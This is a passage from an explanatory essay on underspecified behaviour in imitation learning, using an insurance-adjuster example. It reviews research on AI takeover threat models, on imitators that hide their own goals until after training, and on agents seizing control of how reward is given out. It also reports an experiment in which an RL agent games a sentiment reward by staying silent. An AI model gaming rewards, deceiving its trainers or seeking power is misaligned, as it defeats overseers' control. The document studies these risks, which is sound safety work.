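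Suppose every labelled photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. The method also uses unlabelled photographs, some of which show cows on sand. One network has several outputs, called heads, and training pushes each head to label the original photographs correctly. It also pushes the heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs to be statistically independent, by reducing their mutual information:

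Σ over pairs of answers: p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often one head answers a while the other answers b. The sum is zero if knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Simply rewarding disagreement could produce a second head that uses the same cue as the first but always gives the opposite answer. Two such heads have a mutual information of log 2 if each gives both answers equally often, the same as two identical heads. A head that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds can have a mutual information close to zero. The method then obtains labels for the photographs the heads disagree on most, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

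In one test, every labelled waterbird appeared over water and every labelled landbird over land. Each classifier's score was its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to ignore the background. The new method scored 82.4%. On tests of this kind, it did better with four new labels than two forms of fine-tuning did with 128. It was less successful on a standard collection of faces, where it scored 55% on the worst group. A rival method scored 81%, though its developers had used information about the groups to tune it.

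The insurer could use this method if it had many undecided claims from people who reported sudden damage late. The adjuster would need to decide only a few of them. Before the first flood, the insurer would have no real flood claims to train on and would have to invent some.

### Tests on language models

The easiest way to look for disagreement in a language model is to ask it the same question several times. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this on programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. In one task, the program had to return the largest value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

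The researchers used ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of a set of beginners' programming tasks. On 50–73% of these, all ten of a model's programs behaved identically on the test inputs. On 23–55%, all ten behaved identically but incorrectly, compared with about a tenth of the tasks in their original wording. Disagreement still gave some indication that a description was unclear, since the programs differed 2.8 times as much on average in those cases.

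They also had GPT-4.1-mini ask a question whenever its programs disagreed, with another language model playing a user who knew the right answer. Its success rate on the ambiguous tasks rose from 36% to 51%, while its rate on the original descriptions was 76%. The questions were about differences between its own programs, so they could miss a mistake that all the programs shared. Drawing more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it does so 1% of the time, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

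Using different models doesn't necessarily help much. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) reports that sixteen language models from ten families together produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct interpretations of a psychotherapy case, compared with 1.43 from repeated answers by a single model. How much a model differed from the rest did not depend on how open to interpretation the case was.

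Another approach is to vary the question. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) adds various possible clarifications to a question and measures how much the answers change. On both sets of text questions, this method identified underspecified questions better than the other measures for every model, even when it used only one model. But it can detect an ambiguity only if one of the clarifications reveals it.

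A few answers from a person can also help choose between candidates in a language model. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave 100 heads to a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. Each mistake a head made on a few labelled examples divided its weight by e (about 2.7). On a benchmark of preferences, a model with two billion parameters was right 88.4% of the time without the extra heads and 87.1% with all heads weighted equally. Reweighting on ten examples of each kind raised this to 89.7%. The best possible weighting would have scored 93.1%.

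This could help an insurer that wants to imitate one adjuster but has files from several. But reweighting did no better than equal weights on four datasets where the inputs had changed, for example to photographs from new places. The researchers suspect that none of the heads had learned the right function for those inputs.

### When asking fails

Candidates can't disagree about a detail that is missing from their input. If the insurer's claim form has no box for floods, a clerk might enter the first flood claim as ordinary water damage. Every candidate would then treat it as a burst-pipe claim, and the imitator would decide it without asking for help.

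Even if the imitator queries a human, the answer may come too late. The insurer can leave a claim open overnight, but a self-driving car can't wait for someone to decide whether to brake. De Haan and colleagues also note that it may be impossible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations where an imitator most needs guidance.

The adjuster may not have a settled answer either, since her first decision about a flood may depend on the other claims she has handled recently. An imitator that treats that decision as firm evidence of a fixed rule could then drop the candidate that best predicts her later decisions.

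## Is imitating humans safe if novel behaviour is left open?

If an imitator guesses wrongly what the adjuster would do, the insurer loses some money. Some researchers are concerned with much higher stakes. One hope is that even a very capable AI would be safe if it did only what a person would do. Researchers disagree about whether this hope holds up when the record of human behaviour has gaps.

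### A simpler and stronger planner

In 2019, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that imitation may be unsafe because people plan. An imitator that favours simple explanations should learn something close to the process behind people's decisions, including their planning. But it is unlikely to learn that process exactly. For example, people plan only so far ahead, and an imitator might learn to plan without that limit.

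Planning without limits can also be simpler to describe. Suppose the adjuster tries to save the company money but never thinks more than a year ahead, and no decision in her files had consequences beyond a year. "Save as much as possible" and "save as much as possible within a year" then fit the files equally well. If the limit takes five bits to write down, a prior based on program length gives the unlimited rule 2⁵ = 32 times as much weight. Krueger worried that a strong planner might seek resources and control at people's expense, because it can use them for almost any goal. He was very unsure how much this matters, since an approximate copy of a person may be good enough.

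### A poor imitation of anyone

Cohen and Hutter (2025) take the opposite view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would be imitating humans extremely poorly in both respects, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts such a disaster has to justify every step of their reasoning, and they rebut six arguments for expecting one, including Krueger's.

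As the paper presents Krueger's argument, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator may learn to act optimally instead. The paper replies that a predictor has to account for all of its training data. A few human actions may happen to be optimal, but most are not. A model that predicts human behaviour in most situations and optimal behaviour in a few would be more complex than one that predicts human behaviour everywhere. It is also unclear how anyone could build a dataset of only optimal actions, because people generally can't recognise them.

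Cohen and Hutter add that no human has ever acted optimally in the sense that makes the argument frightening, where an agent takes over the world just to be sure of reaching its goal. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper doesn't go to such extremes. They think the argument relies on two different ideas of competence, one close enough to human behaviour to fit the data and the other extreme enough to be dangerous.

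They also consider a version, which they don't attribute to Krueger, in which the imitator settles on a wrong explanation only a small change away from the right one. They answer that an advanced learner would probably make the change, because training scores each explanation by its own fit to the data.

These replies work well against a planner with no human weaknesses, because people's oversights and half-finished efforts appear throughout the record. They are weaker against the adjuster's missing one-year limit. Both rules fit all her files, so adding the limit would not improve the fit, and the unlimited rule does not rely on a collection of exceptions. A model trained on much of the web would have far more evidence about how far ahead people look.

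In an online discussion, Krueger called a similar reply very good but had not yet decided how conclusive it was. He thought a deep network might discover planning in general before it learned the human limits on planning, which would create a dangerous period during training.

Another of the six arguments concerns a more extreme case of underspecification, in which a model imitates people during training only so that it can pursue its own goal afterwards. This model would fit the training data as well as one that simply imitates. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planning part of such a model only has to help predict the current action, so it has little reason to model the world as lasting beyond the next training update. During training, the planner would only approve the predictions of the part that models people, and a fixed "yes" could replace it. Training should therefore gradually remove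 the planner. They accept that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

### Indistinguishable on which inputs?

Cohen and Hutter's main argument requires an advanced imitator to be hard to tell apart from a person. Training pushes it towards this in the situations the record covers. Suppose one hypothesis is that a person would seize control with probability 0.9 whenever she had the chance, and another is that she never would. If the record shows her passing up ten chances, the first hypothesis becomes ten billion times less probable relative to the second. If the record contains no such chances, their relative probabilities don't change.

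A reader raised this problem in a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper. Nobody has taken total control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so there are no data on what people would do if they could. The reader thought some people would take control. The reader agreed that imitators are probably safe, but mainly because imitation seemed unlikely to make them that powerful.

Another forum user replied that very few people would want extinction even if they had total control, since it would kill their families and friends and leave nobody to admire them. This user also thought most people stop wanting more power at some point, so someone who received $10 million, for example, would not take great risks to turn it into $10 trillion. The first reader was not persuaded and expected at least 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could.

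The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. History includes smaller versions of the choice, such as generals who could have staged a coup, and an imitator could extrapolate from those. But some generals did stage one. A perfect copy of a person might therefore be dangerous if it had enough power, and the danger would come from the demonstrator rather than from a failure of imitation.

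Cohen and Hutter's reply to another of the six arguments suggests a different defence, which relies on the limits of human ability instead of human restraint. Suppose an imitator is continuing a story in which a superintelligent machine takes over the world. A human writer can describe the takeover but can't devise a plan that would work in reality, so a good imitator of the writer wouldn't produce one either. This defence is weaker for thousands of fast copies of the imitator working together, because no person has ever been in that position.

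### Strange behaviour and dangerous behaviour

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that AIs may behave strangely in some new situations but denies that this alone leads to disaster. The essay, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives. Carlsmith argues that a catastrophe requires an AI to behave strangely in the dangerous situations it actually meets, and in a catastrophic way, such as by seeking power over people. He is mainly discussing AIs that follow instructions, but his point also applies to imitators. An imitator that has learned the date rule would treat the man with the burst pipe unfairly, but the harm would be limited.

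Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty keeps the first AI safe, schmonesty may keep the second safe too, as long as the two concepts agree in the new cases that matter. People can trust each other in unusual situations even though their ideas of honesty differ a little. He thinks it isn't enough to point out that many functions fit limited data, because machine learning systems often generalise well anyway. For example, image classifiers can recognise cats in new photographs, even though they make mistakes on doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

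This is a good objection to inferring catastrophe directly from underspecification. But some mistakes are tolerable in an image classifier, and Carlsmith agrees that AIs that might destroy the world must meet a radically higher standard. If an AI has an independent one-in-a-million chance of acting catastrophically in each of a million dangerous situations, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 63%.

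In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that superintelligent AI "would constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because it would be more intelligent and have more options. They compare this with human evolution. The desire for sex used to lead to children, but contraception gave people an option their ancestors never had.

Carlsmith thinks this could happen but doesn't have to. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test it at that level before giving it real power. They could also keep training it on the tasks it is doing, so it never has to generalise far. Even so, he calls the prospect of relying on alien AIs extremely scary.

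Yudkowsky and Soares's answer is weaker against a pure imitator, because copying people doesn't by itself make a system much more capable than they are. It regains its strength when developers want better-than-human performance and train the imitator to achieve a goal.

### What optimisation changes

Carlsmith contrasts recognising a cat in an unusual photograph with making the most cat-like picture possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is usually good enough for recognising one, but a search for the most cat-like picture may end up at exactly the kind of picture where the idea is wrong.

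The same is true of actions. Suppose the adjuster would never forge a document, but her imitator does so once in 10,000 decisions. If the insurer takes one decision per claim from the imitator, forgeries are rare. But if the insurer generates 30,000 possible decisions for one claim and keeps the one that saves the most money, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them involves forgery, and that one may well save the most.

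When developers train an imitator further by reinforcement learning, they often add a penalty for moving away from the original. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(agent‖imitator), here summed over all the agent's actions. If the agent always takes an action that the imitator takes with probability p, that action adds log(1/p) to the divergence. For the forgery, this is log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

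Staying close to a good imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person it imitates. An agent that forges documents exactly as often as the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the adjuster, who never forges anything. The imitator is still good by the training standard, since KL(adjuster‖imitator) is only about 0.0001. Cohen and colleagues prove this point with an example of the same form.

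### After the first flood

Their main theorem applies to the idealised Bayesian imitator, and its proof uses programs that switch to new behaviour after an unprecedented event. Let ξ be the imitator, U the total reward that the agent tries to maximise, and E an event that has just happened for the first time. Let v be any expected reward below the best possible, according to ξ's own predictions of the world. There is then a policy with an expected reward above v whose total divergence from ξ, measured in bits, is less than

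d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(history))

K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, ξ(history) is the probability ξ assigned to everything that has happened so far, and d is a small constant for the code that finds the policy. Cohen and colleagues say the last term is hard to interpret, though v can be chosen to make the product a simple number. The bound does not depend on how well the demonstrator behaved. As with the switching rule, a longer record barely helps.

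Suppose the four terms add up to 30 bits, or about 21 nats. An agent allowed that much divergence could act like the adjuster until the first flood and then pursue reward almost as effectively as possible for the rest of its life. This is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues think it plausibly would, because the surest way for a capable agent to get reward is to take control of how people give it out. The theorem shows that the constraint allows such a policy, but not that training would find it.

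### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, played the student and was also the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive another program scored the reply. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, and the agent's total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

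With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each, and short turns left room for more of them. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent was only moderately successful at staying silent. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated Mixtral's own teacher better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

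A 10-nat budget allows behaviour that Mixtral would produce in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly say nothing even that often, so they think the agent's behaviour was further from a human's than from the imitator's. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Web text may also include damaged transcripts with empty turns. If so, Mixtral could have predicted its training text accurately without accurately predicting how teachers behave.

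Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not test the theorem directly. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and they consider both the model and the further training too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. Silence was simple, but not because it earned the most reward, so the experiment doesn't support their claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. The results come from six runs, after they discarded a seventh in which the agent had learned too little. The results do show that by using a small budget early, an agent can make a model keep following a simple, unhelpful pattern. In longer conversations with the same budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose.

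### Pure imitators and today's models

Cohen and Hutter also helped write the paper with the theorem. The two papers are compatible because an imitator can be safe on its own and still fail to restrain an agent that maximises reward. In their joint paper, Cohen and Hutter defend only systems trained to be as human-like as possible. They think sufficiently competent agents with long-term plans could well cause human extinction, and they suggest that regulators treat such agents differently from human-like imitators.

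The leading language models don't fit neatly into either group. Cohen and colleagues described them in 2024 as reinforcement learning agents with a penalty for moving away from a purely predictive model. The case for pure imitation therefore doesn't show that these models are safe, even though their training began with imitation.

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to the imitator that asks for help. If that imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action, an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The constraint could also limit how far the agent surpasses people.
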